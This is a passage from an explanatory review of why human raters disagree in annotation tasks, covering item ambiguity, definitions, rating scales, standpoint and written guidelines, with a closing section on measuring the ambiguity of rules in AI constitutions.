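- **Shared reference.** One text mentions a monument that Nur Jahan, the wife of Jahangir, built for her father, who served as Mughal Prime Minister. Raters had to decide whether it follows that Jahangir served as Mughal Prime Minister. The two sentences conflict if they concern the same term of office, but both men could have served at different times. Of 100 raters, 45 chose "neither", 31 chose "contradicts" and 24 chose "follows".
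- **Time.** A sentence may be true at one moment and uncertain at another, and the guidelines did not specify which moment to consider.
- **Questions.** Some items asked whether one question was true given another, although questions are neither true nor false. For "Where is art?" and "What is the place of virtue?", 59 raters chose "neither" and 40 chose "contradicts". Jiang and de Marneffe suspect that raters made up a rule based on how far the words differed.

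In a first round, Jiang and de Marneffe looked for potential causes of disagreement in 400 items, each labelled by 100 people, and found at least one in 389. Their counts add up to 267 of these items (69%) affected by uncertainty in the sentences, 87 (22%) by underspecified guidelines and 56 (14%) by annotator behaviour. The percentages total more than 100 because some items had several causes. In a second round, underspecified guidelines affected 31 of 110 items (28%).

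These figures depend on where the classifiers drew the line between item and task. Jiang and de Marneffe point out that raters saw each pair of sentences without surrounding text, which would resolve many of the uncertainties, including those about reference and time. Some of the 22% could therefore count as item ambiguity. The classifiers also worked from the sentences and the pattern of labels, and did not ask the raters what they had understood.

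A gap in the guidelines doesn't always cause disagreement, because raters may all fill it the same way. At least 80 of the 100 raters chose the same label for 15% of the items with unclear reference, 20% of the questions and 25% of the items with unclear timing. A researcher who checked only the items with low agreement would miss these gaps, and a new group of raters might fill them differently.

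*Why Don't You Do It Right?* (Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues, 2023) classifies disagreements about offensive language. A trained linguist judged why annotators disagreed on 2,574 tweets where at least one of five crowdworkers had differed from the rest. The most likely cause was the annotators' subjectivity for 66% of the tweets, ambiguity in the tweet for 20%, missing information for 14% and carelessness for 0.5%. About 40% of the tweets had more than one cause.

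This scheme has no category for task wording, although Sandri and colleagues mention poorly described guidelines in their introduction as a possible source of disagreement. The absence of task wording from the results therefore doesn't show that the crowdworkers all read the task alike. Disagreements about what "offensive" meant had to be put in other categories, and many may be under "subjectivity". Swearing is a common type in that category, as in a tweet predicting that a second wave of covid-19 would "be a bitch". Sandri and colleagues explain that some people find such words hurtful while others hardly notice them. But two people who react the same way could produce the same split in labels if they disagree about whether "offensive" covers all bad language or only language aimed at somebody.

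The linguist also inferred "personal bias", another type of subjectivity, partly from a tweet's topic, assuming that divisive subjects such as politics bring out people's biases. The crowdworkers never explained their answers, so this is a guess, though a reasonable one. A second linguist classified 200 of the tweets and agreed only moderately with the first, with a kappa of 0.59.

*A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023), a survey of toxicity annotation, restores unclear task descriptions to the list of main causes, alongside differences between raters, problems with the comments and true randomness. It does not report how much disagreement each cause accounts for. It counts raters' personal standards for toxicity as differences between raters, which raises the same difficulty as Sandri and colleagues' "subjectivity", because a personal standard may express a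 value or simply reflect what the rater takes "toxic" to mean.

Together, these studies give no general estimate of how much disagreement comes from the task's wording. The figures of 22% and 28% apply to one unusual task, and the figure of zero for offensive language results from the choice of categories.

### The object being judged

Raters may agree about what "harmful" means and still apply it to different things. Suppose a user asks an assistant to translate an abusive letter she received in a foreign language, and the assistant translates it accurately. Ruth and Daniel both read "harmful" as "offensive". Ruth judges the translated text, which is vile, and ticks "yes". Daniel judges the assistant's action, which helped the user understand her letter, and ticks "no". In other cases, raters have judged a whole conversation when the designer wanted a rating of the last reply.

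A pair of sentences in Jiang and de Marneffe's data can also be read in two ways. In the first, the writer calls it unfortunate that magnet schools began to undo desegregation in Charlotte. In the second, desegregation was ending there "thanks to" those schools. A rater who considers only what happened will conclude that the second follows from the first. A rater who also considers how each writer felt about it may find a contradiction, because the first writer regrets the change and the second seems to welcome it. Of 100 raters, 81 chose "follows" and 13 chose "contradicts".

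Raters also need to know how much text counts as one item. A researcher whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed had labelled trial transcripts for gender stereotypes. Lawyers and witnesses kept interrupting each other, and her team couldn't tell whether to label a broken exchange once or three times. The team chose longer passages to improve agreement, but then they could no longer count how often a stereotype was repeated, which may matter to its effect on listeners.

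The clearest evidence about the object of judgement comes from *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026), a collection of Reddit comments in six languages. Three annotators labelled each comment. If they thought it carried a toxic message, they wrote down what they took to be the main one, then answered questions about it, such as whom it concerned, whether it was about the person's behaviour or nature, and whether it referred to the past, present or future.

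This design allowed annotators to answer the same questions about different messages. For the English comments in which all three annotators found a toxic message, they agreed moderately on whom the message concerned (kappa 0.50) but very little on what kind of message it was (kappa 0.06). A researcher who saw only the second figure might conclude that the annotators were guessing.

Schouten and colleagues therefore had the annotators explain their disagreements on 47 of the 499 English comments. The annotators compared answers, corrected their own mistakes and chose an explanation for each remaining difference. They called two answers "orthogonal" if both were correct at once, "subjective" if they rested on different but defensible views, and "disjunct" if they could not explain the difference in these or other ways. They decided the final classification partly by majority vote and partly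 by discussion.

One of the comments was a complaint about police violence at a Belgian protest. One annotator's answers amounted to the message that the police had behaved badly compared with the protesters. The second annotator's answers made no comparison, and the third's differed from the second's only in putting the bad behaviour in the past. All three accepted that these answers were compatible. Another comment linked an earthquake in Turkey to President Erdoğan's religious politics. One annotator labelled a message about harm to Muslim Turks, another a message about Erdoğan himself, and the third a message about his government.

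Before this review, all three annotators had given identical answers on between 34% and 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected mistakes and counted compatible answers as agreement, they agreed on at least 72% of comments for every question. For the question about the time to which the message referred, agreement rose from 34% to 77%. Most of the remaining differences were "subjective", usually because the annotators had understood the comment differently, so these are largely cases of item ambiguity. Between 0% and 9% of comments, depending on the question, were "disjunct".

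The compatible answers nearly fit the definition of a purely interpretive disagreement, since each annotator accepted the others' answers about the messages they had chosen. But the annotators could see those answers before deciding whether they were compatible, and may have been generous to their colleagues. All three had also already agreed that each of the 47 comments contained a toxic message, so the review provides little evidence about disagreements over whether a comment was toxic at all, which matter most to a moderator.

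### The criterion

Raters judging the same item may look for different properties in it. An earlier review of 115 datasets about media bias had found that most relied on varying and often unstated definitions. In *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026) tested how much such differences change the ratings by giving people different definitions of the same term.

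Each of 354 people recruited in the United States read six news articles from a set of 300. They rated each article for linguistic, gender, political and context bias, for a total of 8,496 ratings. For each kind of bias, they used a six-point scale to show how far they agreed with a statement that began "In my opinion, this article contains" and named that bias.

Each kind of bias had three definitions, all from existing research. One definition of linguistic bias covered loaded words, as when a reporter writes that police "crushed a mob" instead of "dispersed the crowd". Another covered grammar that hides who is responsible, as in "benefits were cut", which omits the minister who cut them. The third covered only demeaning labels for people, such as "junkies". Each definition had a short version with one example and a long version with three examples and more explanation.

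This gave six definitions for each kind of bias. Wessel and colleagues randomly assigned one to each participant, who never saw the others. The groups should therefore have had similar values and beliefs on average, so consistent differences between them came from the definitions. The table gives the main results.

| Kind of bias | The three definitions | Largest gap between average ratings | Variation due to the choice of definition | Alpha among people with the same definition |
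|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic | Loaded words; grammar that hides who acted; demeaning labels | 0.8 points | 4.4% | 0.17 |
| Gender | One gender more visible; stereotypes; irrelevant personal details | 0.3 points | 1.1% | 0.11 |
| Context | Missing facts; unequal treatment of sources; needless emotional detail | 0.2 points | 0.4% | 0.18 |
| Political | Praise or criticism of one side; choice of issues; framing of the same facts | 0.2 points | 0.3% | 0.56 |

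The choice of definition had a statistically detectable effect on ratings of all four kinds of bias, but the effect was substantial only for linguistic bias. The average rating for linguistic bias was 3.77 when the definition was about loaded words, 3.40 when it was about grammar and 2.97 when it was about demeaning labels. This is a large shift on a six-point scale, given that all the participants believed they were rating "linguistic bias".

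The length of the definition mattered much less. Longer definitions raised the average rating for linguistic bias from 3.24 to 3.50 and had no detectable effect on the other three kinds. Length accounted for 0.6% of the variation in the ratings of linguistic bias, against about 4% for the choice of definition. The longer versions only elaborated on the same idea and contained no rules for borderline cases, so the result doesn't show that longer guidelines in general are useless. Experiments that add or remove whole sets of guidelines test that separately.

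Participants had little chance of noticing the problem, because each definition was clear on its own and they rated them all as about equally clear. More confident participants gave more extreme ratings, but Wessel and colleagues found no sign that confidence increased agreement. For three of the four kinds of bias, all except context bias, the definition affected ratings of articles in the middle of the scale more than ratings of clear cases.

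Wessel and colleagues also examined whether participants' politics could explain the ratings. After allowing for the definitions, they concluded that political orientation and attitudes to gender each had an effect of no more than 0.10 points in either direction. This suggests that the definition mattered more than the rater's values, but there are two reasons for caution. First, the limit probably applies to each step on the political scale, because this kind of analysis normally gives the effect of a continuous measure as a slope. Over the seven steps from very liberal to very conservative, the effect could then be as large as 0.7 points. Second, the articles came from outlets on the left, in the centre and on the right. If liberals found more bias in conservative articles and conservatives found more in liberal ones, these differences could cancel out in the average.

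People who used the same definition did not agree much either. Wessel and colleagues had several people rate the same article under the same definition in 15% of the possible combinations. Alpha for these ratings was 0.39 overall, and two people's ratings differed by 1.36 points on average. For gender bias, alpha was so low that the true value could be zero. Participants rated political bias most consistently, and the choice of definition affected those ratings least. People may already share a fairly settled idea of political bias.

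Participants given the same definition might have disagreed because they viewed the articles differently, used different thresholds, or understood the definition differently. Each person rated an article only once, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement was chance. The definitions also shifted the average ratings, but they explain less than 5% of the variation between individual ratings, even for linguistic bias. Wessel and colleagues chose definitions and examples that were as far apart as they could defend, so their experiment shows how different readings affect ratings, but not how often raters arrive at different readings by themselves.

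Wessel and colleagues ran the same test on four language models, whose ratings nearly always changed more with the definition than people's did. GPT-4o's average rating for gender bias varied by 0.96 points between definitions, compared with 0.34 for the participants. The researchers suspect that people already have a broad idea of "bias" and keep using it whichever definition they receive, while the models follow the wording more literally. If so, a definition only partly replaces a rater's own understanding of the term.

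### Everyday words

Designers usually think to define technical or contested terms such as "bias", but they are less likely to define everyday words. American health surveys commonly ask, "Have you smoked at least 100 cigarettes in your entire life?" The survey researchers Suessbrick, Schober and Conrad found that respondents interpreted the ordinary words in questions like this quite differently. For example, some counted only cigarettes they had finished, while others counted any cigarette they had taken a puff from.

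How a respondent understands a single word can change her answer to a survey question. Suppose a survey asks a woman whether she has smoked 100 cigarettes. As a student, she finished 40 and took a few puffs of another 80 that belonged to friends. She has smoked 40 if only finished cigarettes count, and 120 if a few puffs are enough. She remembers all of this perfectly and has no reason to hide it, but her answer depends on how she understands "smoked". A friend with the same history could give the opposite answer.

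Differences in interpretation are easier to see in survey questions, because respondents report on their own lives and their answers depend little on their values. In a rating task, everyday words such as "reply", "contains" and "user" can also be read in different ways. For example, raters deciding whether a reply "contains" medical advice may disagree about whether a suggestion to see a doctor counts.

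### The threshold and the scale

Raters who look for the same property in the same object may still disagree about how much of it earns a particular score, so one may give a 4 out of 5 where another gives a 2. The political scientist Gary King and colleagues developed anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of imaginary people or situations, to correct for this in surveys. Respondents rate several vignettes on the same scale they use for themselves, and the researcher works out from those ratings how each respondent uses the scale.

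A designer can adapt the method to items. Suppose Ruth and Daniel have to rate how rude assistants' replies are, from 1 to 5. Before they start, the designer gives them three sample replies about the missing bracket.

| Sample reply | Ruth | Daniel |
|---|---|---|
| A: "Check your brackets." | 2 | 1 |
| B: "As I already told you, check your brackets." | 4 | 2 |
| C: "Only a fool would have left out the bracket." | 5 | 4 |

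Ruth and Daniel put the samples in the same order, but Ruth gives higher scores throughout. She gives a new reply 4 and he gives it 2. Each had given sample B that same score, so despite the two-point difference, both think the new reply is as rude as B.

Ruth and Daniel then both give another reply a 4. Ruth considers it as rude as B, while Daniel considers it as rude as C, so he finds it ruder than she does even though their scores match.

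With three samples, the designer can replace each raw score with one of seven positions: below A, level with A, between A and B, level with B, between B and C, level with C, and above C. Both raters put the first new reply in the fourth position, level with B. Ruth puts the second reply there too, but Daniel puts it in the sixth, level with C.

Correcting ratings with vignettes can reverse a result. King and colleagues found that people in China rated their own say in government higher than people in Mexico did, although Mexicans could vote a government out of office. After the correction, the Mexican respondents' ratings were higher.

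The method assumes that each respondent uses the scale the same way for the vignettes as for whatever else they rate. If Ruth is strict with the samples because she knows the designer is checking them, and relaxes afterwards, her positions will be wrong. The method also assumes that all respondents see the vignettes the same way, even if they use the numbers differently.

The second assumption is harder to accept for ratings than for surveys of health or political influence. Daniel may have given sample C a lower score because he thinks calling someone a fool is friendly banter. In that case he and Ruth disagree about sample C itself, and the correction would remove their disagreement from the data by treating it as a difference in how they use numbers. Samples work best when the raters don't seriously disagree about them, which is hard to arrange if the criterion is moral.

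### The standpoint

A question about a reaction should make clear whose reaction it concerns. "Do you find this offensive?" asks raters for their own response, while "Would most people find this offensive?" asks them to predict how others would respond. Ruth might answer "yes" to the first because a joke offends her and "no" to the second because she knows her friends would laugh. If she and Daniel disagree about the second question, they hold different beliefs about how most people would react, and a survey could show which of them is right.

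The question "Is this offensive?" doesn't specify whose reaction raters should judge. Suppose a joke offends three of ten raters, and all ten correctly believe that it would not offend most people. If the designer asks about the raters' own reactions, three will answer "yes". If the designer asks about most people's reactions, none will. If the designer asks only whether the joke is offensive, two of the offended raters might answer for themselves and the third for people in general. The two resulting "yes" answers would undercount the offended raters and be misleading as a prediction about the public.

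Designers can also confuse the two standpoints when they use the results. Zhang and colleagues distinguish the probability that a rater with limited time finds a comment toxic from the probability that an average reader would. A project may collect the first and treat it as the second. Better wording will only partly remove the difference between them, because raters who know whose reaction to consider may still predict it badly or hurry.

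Small words can also change whose standpoint annotators take. Schouten and colleagues asked their annotators whether a comment "might be (perceived as) potentially toxic". An annotator could answer "yes" on behalf of almost any imaginable reader. The annotators judged roughly half of the comments to be potentially toxic, a higher proportion than in other collections. Schouten and colleagues attribute this partly to the word "might" and partly to their use of a language model to select conversations likely to be toxic. In the later questions about attitudes, they specified the standpoint, asking separately about the author of the comment, the general public and experts.

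## What written guidelines do to disagreement

A designer can use written guidelines to specify what a criterion means, which object raters should judge and whose standpoint they should take. Detailed guidelines can bring raters' answers much closer together, but a short definition often doesn't. No set of rules covers every item.

### How guidelines narrow the possible readings

Guidelines reduce interpretive disagreement by ruling out readings of the task. Suppose four raters each read the question "Is the reply harmful?" differently. The table shows how a designer could rule out three of those readings.

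| Reading of "harmful" | Guideline that rules it out |
|---|---|
| Offensive | Definition: "harmful" means likely to cause injury |
| Likely to cause injury, including distress | Exclusion rule: do not count hurt feelings |
| Likely to injure the user physically | Inclusion rule: count injuries to other people |
| Likely to injure anyone physically | None |

All four raters should now share the last reading, but they may still disagree about how likely an injury has to be. The designer can add worked cases, which are sample items with the correct rating and a reason for it. For example, a reply that tells a man to stand his ladder on wet grass is harmful, but one that recommends jogging is not, although joggers sometimes sprain an ankle. Raters have to decide how far each case extends. One may take the ladder case to cover every risk of a fall, and another only the risks that a sensible person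 would avoid.

Tie-breaking rules apply when the other rules conflict or leave a rater in doubt. One might be to count dangerous advice as harmful even if it comes with a warning, and another might be to tick "not harmful" when unsure. The second rule makes ratings match without making raters agree about the reply, so a designer who uses it should ask raters to record when they relied on it.

Guidelines can also reintroduce the disagreement they were meant to settle. One set of hate speech guidelines listed 11 criteria, but Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* that several of them invite a personal response. One criterion was whether a post uses a "problematic" hashtag, and raters can disagree about what is "problematic" as easily as about what is "hateful".

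### Prescriptive and descriptive annotation

Röttger and colleagues distinguish two ways of designing a rating task. In prescriptive annotation, raters apply one stated standard, whatever their own view. A social media company needs this to train a filter on its content policy. In descriptive annotation, raters report their own views, which is what a researcher needs to learn what different people find hateful.

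Neither design is better in general, but a designer who doesn't choose between them may end up with ratings that don't reliably follow one standard or clearly record raters' opinions. Röttger and colleagues examined 11 collections of ratings of hate speech and other abuse, and judged that two did not clearly follow either design.

In prescriptive annotation, disagreement means that a rater misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines were inadequate. The designer can correct the rater or clarify the rule, and an agreement coefficient roughly measures data quality. In descriptive annotation, disagreement may be what the researcher hoped to record, or it may be a mistake, which is hard to detect when no answer counts as correct. An agreement coefficient then shows at best how subjective the task is.

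Interpretive disagreement is a fault in both designs, though it is easy to overlook in descriptive annotation, where the designer wants raters to answer differently. Their answers are comparable only if they answer the same question. Suppose a researcher asks Ruth and Daniel, "Do you personally find this reply harmful?" and they disagree about the remark on the missing bracket only because they read "harmful" differently. The researcher will record a difference of opinion that Ruth and Daniel do not have. A descriptive task therefore needs guidelines too, but they should explain only the question and leave the answer open.

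### An experiment with three sets of instructions

Röttger and colleagues tested how much instructions affect agreement. They recruited 60 people in the United Kingdom through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and randomly assigned them to three groups of 20, each with ten men and ten women. Everyone labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful, in the same order.

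The first group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" and had instructions to ignore what other people might think. The second group decided whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines and instructions to disregard their own feelings. The third group had the same task as the second but received only a short definition, which classes a post as hate speech if it is abusive and targets a protected group, such as women, or members of one.

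| Instructions | Average percentage agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal question | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Full guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Fleiss' kappa is a version of kappa for more than two raters. In the group with the personal question, chance alone would have produced about 67% agreement, calculated from the two figures in that row.

Raters with full guidelines agreed with each other far more than raters in the other groups did, and the difference was too large to plausibly be due to chance. Raters with the short definition agreed no more than those who gave their personal opinions. These two groups also tended to disagree about the same posts, so Röttger and colleagues suggest that raters with little instruction fall back on their own views even when asked to apply a standard.

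The size of the effect may not carry over to other tasks. Röttger and colleagues deliberately chose posts on which one of three earlier raters had disagreed with the other two. When most items are clear, there is less disagreement for guidelines to reduce. The experiment also tested only one set of guidelines, so it can't show which parts helped. The request to disregard personal feelings may have contributed, since it does not appear in the third group's prompt as printed in the paper.

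The rise in kappa from 0.15 to 0.78 doesn't show how much of the original disagreement was interpretive, because guidelines can also make ratings match when raters disagree in belief or attitude. If the guidelines tell raters not to count hurt feelings, Ruth and Daniel will both tick "not harmful", even if they still disagree about whether a small humiliation matters. Similarly, guidelines that list dangerous doses will stop raters from disagreeing about which doses are dangerous.

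### Why a definition may shift answers without improving agreement

An earlier German experiment, *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations* (Ross, Rist and colleagues, 2017), compared ratings made with and without a definition of hate speech, using tweets about the arrival of refugees in Europe. The researchers first labelled tweets themselves and reached an alpha of only 0.38, although they knew the published definitions.

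They then showed 20 tweets to 56 people. A randomly chosen group of 25 saw Twitter's rule against hateful conduct at the start and again above every tweet, while the other 31 saw no definition. Participants decided whether each tweet was hate speech and whether Twitter should ban it, and rated how offensive it was from 1 to 6.

| | With definition | Without definition |
|---|---|---|
| Said the tweet was hate speech | 32.6% | 40.3% |
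| Said Twitter should ban it | 32.6% | 17.6% |
| Average offensiveness | 3.49 | 3.42 |

Only the difference in the second row was statistically reliable. The definition nearly doubled the share of answers in favour of a ban but did not consistently raise agreement. Alpha ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across the two groups and three questions, whereas Krippendorff recommends at least 0.80 for most purposes.

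People who saw the definition gave the same answer to the questions about hate speech and about a ban in all but 18 of 500 cases. Ross and colleagues conclude that these people had partly aligned their own opinions with the definition. But the participants may instead have read the question about a ban differently. The definition was a Twitter rule about what users may not do, and it was printed above the tweet, so a participant could easily take "Should this be banned from Twitter?" to mean "Does this break Twitter's rule?" People who didn't see the definition were more likely to consider whether they favoured a ban. If so, the definition changed which question people answered, and their opinions about banning may not have changed.

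A definition can shift answers without improving agreement if it affects everyone in roughly the same way. Suppose three of ten raters would ban a tweet. Of the 45 possible pairs of raters, 24 (53%) agree. A definition then makes everyone a little stricter, and three more raters favour a ban. Now six would ban the tweet, and 21 pairs (47%) agree. The share of raters favouring a ban has doubled, but they are about as divided as before.

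The results of the two experiments are therefore compatible. Both short definitions left the hardest judgement to the raters. Ross and colleagues mention the sentence "the refugees will live off our money", which makes a sweeping and perhaps unfair claim about a group. Raters using Twitter's rule have to decide whether it "directly attacks" refugees, and those using the short British definition have to decide whether it is "abusive". Each definition replaces one vague term with another. Full guidelines can specify the label for this kind of sentence. Greater length alone may not help, since the longer definitions in the experiment by Wessel and colleagues had no rules for borderline cases and changed ratings very little.

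### Disagreement before and after guidelines

Research teams sometimes write guidelines partway through a project and then compare disagreement before and after. Chehbouni, Roshan and colleagues (2024) did this in *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms*, a study of Llama 2, Meta's family of language models. They asked the models to complete harmless sentences such as "Mohammed got into the plane to" and changed the name to see whether the models treated some groups worse. They sorted more than 21,000 outputs into six categories, including ordinary answers, partial answers, refusals, and refusals that implied something harmful about the person.

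Two people labelled each output, and a third settled any disagreement. For the smallest Llama 2 model, the first two disagreed on about 8% of the outputs they labelled before the guidelines existed and about 3% of those they labelled afterwards.

This comparison is weak evidence that the guidelines caused the drop. The annotators judged different outputs before and after the guidelines were written, so the later ones may have been easier. About 74% of this model's outputs were ordinary answers, and a run of these could lower the disagreement rate by itself. The annotators also wrote the paper. They had gained practice by the time they wrote the guidelines, and they already knew what they meant by each rule. Strangers using the same rules might have agreed less. To isolate the effect of the guidelines, the team would have had to give the same outputs to two new groups and show the guidelines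 to only one, much as Röttger and colleagues did.

Among the remaining disagreements for the same model, Chehbouni and colleagues counted 93 over whether an output was a partial answer or a failure to answer, and 66 over whether it was a full or a partial answer. One output was a message congratulating William on his marriage, with "[insert name here]" in place of his wife's name. One annotator accepted this as a full answer, and another considered it partial. A rule about unfilled blanks would settle such cases.

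In another output, Tanaka had never visited Lebanon because he was too busy with his job as a ninja. An annotator with an East Asian background labelled this harmful, while a North African annotator did not. They may have disagreed about what "harmful" covers, but one of them may have noticed a stereotype that the other missed, so a rule might not settle the case.

### Finding the gaps before raters fall into them

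Designers often can't see the gaps in their own guidelines, because they know what they meant. *In Search of Ambiguity* (Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease, 2021) tests a way of recruiting raters to look for these gaps before the main work starts. Its example is the question "Is there a dog in this image?", which seems simple until a rater sees a wolf, a statue of a dog or a stuffed toy. The question is clear for most photographs, and a photograph of a stuffed toy is itself clear. The doubt arises only when a rater has to decide whether the toy counts as a dog.

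The method has three stages:

1. **Find.** Raters read the draft instructions and search the internet for images that would be hard to label. They give each image a short tag, such as "toy dog", to explain the difficulty.
2. **Resolve.** The requester chooses some of these images and decides the correct label for each.
3. **Label.** Raters do the main task with the decided examples added to the instructions.

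In the first stage, Pradhan and colleagues collected 15 examples from people who worked alone and 15 from people who could see what earlier workers had found. Of the second group's examples, 93% were plausible cases of ambiguity, compared with 60% of those from people who worked alone.

Some of the examples surprised the researchers. One worker submitted a photograph of a Chihuahua tagged "toy dog", which the researchers learned is also a term for small breeds. Another submitted a picture of a man, which looked like spam until the researchers recognised him as the television personality Dog the Bounty Hunter.

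Pradhan and colleagues then tested the effect on accuracy with 40 images and six versions of the task. Raters were nearly always more accurate with examples than without, and ambiguous examples helped more than random ones. Tags alone worked better than images alone or tags and images together. The researchers suspect that a single image may represent a general concept badly. A rater who sees one bronze statue labelled "no" may not realise that the rule covers all lifeless objects.

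The raters also applied the examples to related cases. When the instructions showed that a robot dog did not count, they became better at rejecting stuffed toys. They improved less on wolves and foxes, probably because many of them couldn't tell these animals from dogs, a problem that clarifying the question would not solve.

The experiment also showed that a designer should look for gaps even where raters agree, because raters can share a reading that the requester did not intend. In one version of the task, the requester wanted wolves and foxes to count as dogs, which most people would not expect. In another, the requester asked for "fake dogs" but meant animals that people confuse with dogs. Nine raters labelled each image with the help of ordinary examples, yet for the ambiguous images in these two tasks, the majority was wrong more than half the time. On some kinds of image, the raters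 agreed strongly on the wrong answer.

### Asking raters which rule they applied

Matching labels can also hide that raters relied on different parts of the guidelines. In *Let Guidelines Guide You*, Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues (2024) propose that raters choose the guideline that fits an item instead of a label. The researcher then converts each guideline into a label using a fixed rule that the raters never see.

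They tested this on 200 sentences from news articles, with 12 guidelines for deciding whether a sentence was subjective or objective. Two annotators chose labels in the usual way, and two others chose guidelines. The second pair chose different guidelines for 115 sentences, but in 66 of these (57%) their choices led to the same label. The usual method would have recorded those 66 cases as agreement.

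Some of these hidden differences are not interpretive disagreements, because a sentence can satisfy two guidelines at once, and two annotators who read the guidelines the same way may each choose a different one. After discussion, the pair resolved 15 of the disagreements by accepting both sets of guidelines. In 72 cases they settled on one annotator's choice, and in 25 they chose something new. The number of changed choices suggests that at least one annotator had often misread either the sentence or the guidelines, but it doesn't show which of the two.

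The usual method, choosing labels, makes it easier for raters to drift from the guidelines. The two annotators who used it reported relying increasingly on their own criteria and consulting the guidelines mainly for difficult sentences. They may have remembered the rules correctly, but there was no way to tell from their labels.

Annotators took about 150 minutes to choose guidelines for each batch of 100 sentences, compared with 60 minutes to choose labels. An earlier project on antisemitism had asked annotators to give both a label and the guideline behind it. Ruggeri and colleagues object that annotators can then choose the label first and look for a guideline to justify it. Hiding the labels makes this harder, though an experienced annotator can probably guess which guidelines lead to "subjective". A designer with a limited budget could use the method on a small sample and add a "no guideline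 fits" option to find cases the guidelines do not cover.

### Why no guideline covers every case

Repairs of this kind never make guidelines complete, because rules have what the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called "open texture". In his best-known example, a rule forbids vehicles in a park. The rule clearly applies to an ordinary car, but less clearly to a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Its author could list all of these and still not have considered an electric wheelchair or a delivery robot.

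Hart gave two reasons why this happens. People who make rules cannot foresee every combination of circumstances, and their aims are partly unsettled until an unexpected case forces them to choose. Someone who bans vehicles to keep a park quiet may never have asked whether quiet matters more than a child's pleasure in a toy car with an electric motor. The requester who asked for images of dogs may have no view about robot dogs until a rater finds one, and then has to make a new decision.

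*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a school rule that students may not use AI for their homework. If a student uses AI to quiz herself on the course material, the rule does not forbid it, but does not clearly allow it either.

Their method measures how far a rule leaves such cases open. Raters answer two questions about each case: does the rule permit it, and does the rule prohibit it? A rater who says only that the rule permits the case scores 1, and one who says only that it prohibits the case scores 0. A rater who answers "no" to both scores 0.5, as does one who answers "yes" to both. If x̄ is the average of these scores, the ambiguity of the rule for that case is:

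d = 4x̄(1 − x̄)

The ambiguity is 0 when all the raters give the same definite answer, and its maximum is 1, when the average is 0.5. Suppose four raters all say that the rule neither permits nor prohibits the student's quiz. Each scores 0.5, so the ambiguity is 1. If two of them are instead sure that the rule permits the quiz and the other two are sure that it prohibits it, the average is still 0.5 and the ambiguity is still 1.

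Dong and colleagues show that the measure of ambiguity can be divided into indecision within raters and differences between them. A designer should treat the two differently, because undecided raters can notice that a rule doesn't settle a case and report it, while raters who are confident of opposite answers have no reason to ask for help.

The second part measures other kinds of disagreement along with interpretive disagreement. Dong and colleagues recommend raters with a wide range of viewpoints, such as administrators and student activists for a rule about speech on campus. An activist may interpret a rule narrowly because she dislikes it. She may also read a rule against "dangerous" speech the same way an administrator does but disagree about which speeches are dangerous. The measure would count both as ambiguity in the rule.

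### Measuring and reducing the ambiguity of a rule

AI developers face the same problem when they guide a model with written principles, often called a "constitution". A model may have to judge whether a reply complies with a principle, and developers can use those judgements in training. Under a principle such as "minimize harm", the model could count only physical harm, or also emotional harm and damage to someone's reputation. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) borrows ideas from American law to measure and reduce this ambiguity.

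They give the same rule and the same conversation to a panel of interpreters, who decide whether the AI's behaviour complies with the rule. They then calculate the entropy of the verdicts, a standard measure of how evenly a set of answers is spread. If P(y) is the share of interpreters who reach verdict y, the entropy is:

D = −Σ P(y) log P(y)

With five interpreters and two possible verdicts, the entropy is 0 bits if all five agree, about 0.72 bits if one dissents, and about 0.97 bits if they split three to two.

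Five language models interpreted 56 principles adapted from those the AI company Anthropic wrote for its model Claude. For 20 of the principles, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations tested. For two, that share was above 85%. One of these two required replies to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", which is hard to apply to a reply about a spreadsheet formula.

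The first remedy is to keep the rule as it is and give the interpreters instructions for reading it. He and colleagues wrote 12 interpretive strategies, based on the principles that judges use to interpret statutes. One was to keep narrowly to the wording, and another was to read the rule broadly in light of its purpose. They tested the strategies on 5,000 real conversations with the five rules that had caused the most disagreement. For all five rules, disagreement was at or near its highest when the models received no strategy. Many of the strategies reduced disagreement about a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for the rule about humanity's benefit.

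Shrinking the set of permitted strategies can increase disagreement, although He et al. argue that it cannot. Suppose ten strategies lead to the verdict "complies" and two lead to "violates", which gives an entropy of 0.65. If the designer keeps only four strategies, two on each side, the entropy rises to 1. Disagreement is certain to disappear only if the designer chooses a single strategy and every interpreter applies it in the same way. He et al. acknowledge that in practice not every strategy helped consistently.

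The second remedy is to rewrite the rule. One model judges conversations under each of the 12 strategies in turn, to simulate 12 interpreters. Where the verdicts conflict, the system revises the rule's wording and tests it again. He and colleagues report that this, too, made judgements significantly more consistent.

In its general form, their method also penalizes undesirable rules, such as those that are too long or too far from the original. Without this penalty, the easiest way to remove disagreement would be to write a rule that nobody wants. For example, all interpreters would agree about whether a reply contains at least one word, but a developer would learn nothing useful from their verdicts. Revising guidelines for human raters carries the same risk. Raters will agree more about "contains a swear word" than about "insults the user", but if they follow the first rule they will miss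 the remark about the fool who left out the bracket.

All the interpreters were language models, so these results don't show that the same revisions would make human raters agree more. Models can also disagree because one of them has misunderstood the conversation, and entropy doesn't distinguish this from disagreement about what the rule means.

### Combining several clear rules

Raters can agree about what every rule means and still reach different verdicts, because the guidelines do not specify how to combine the rules. Suppose a task asks which of two replies is better and lists three rules: prefer the politer reply, the shorter reply and the more accurate reply. Ruth and Daniel agree that the first reply is politer and shorter and that the second is more accurate. Ruth chooses the first because it satisfies more rules, while Daniel chooses the second because he puts accuracy above everything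 else. A rule for resolving such conflicts would fill this gap in the guidelines.

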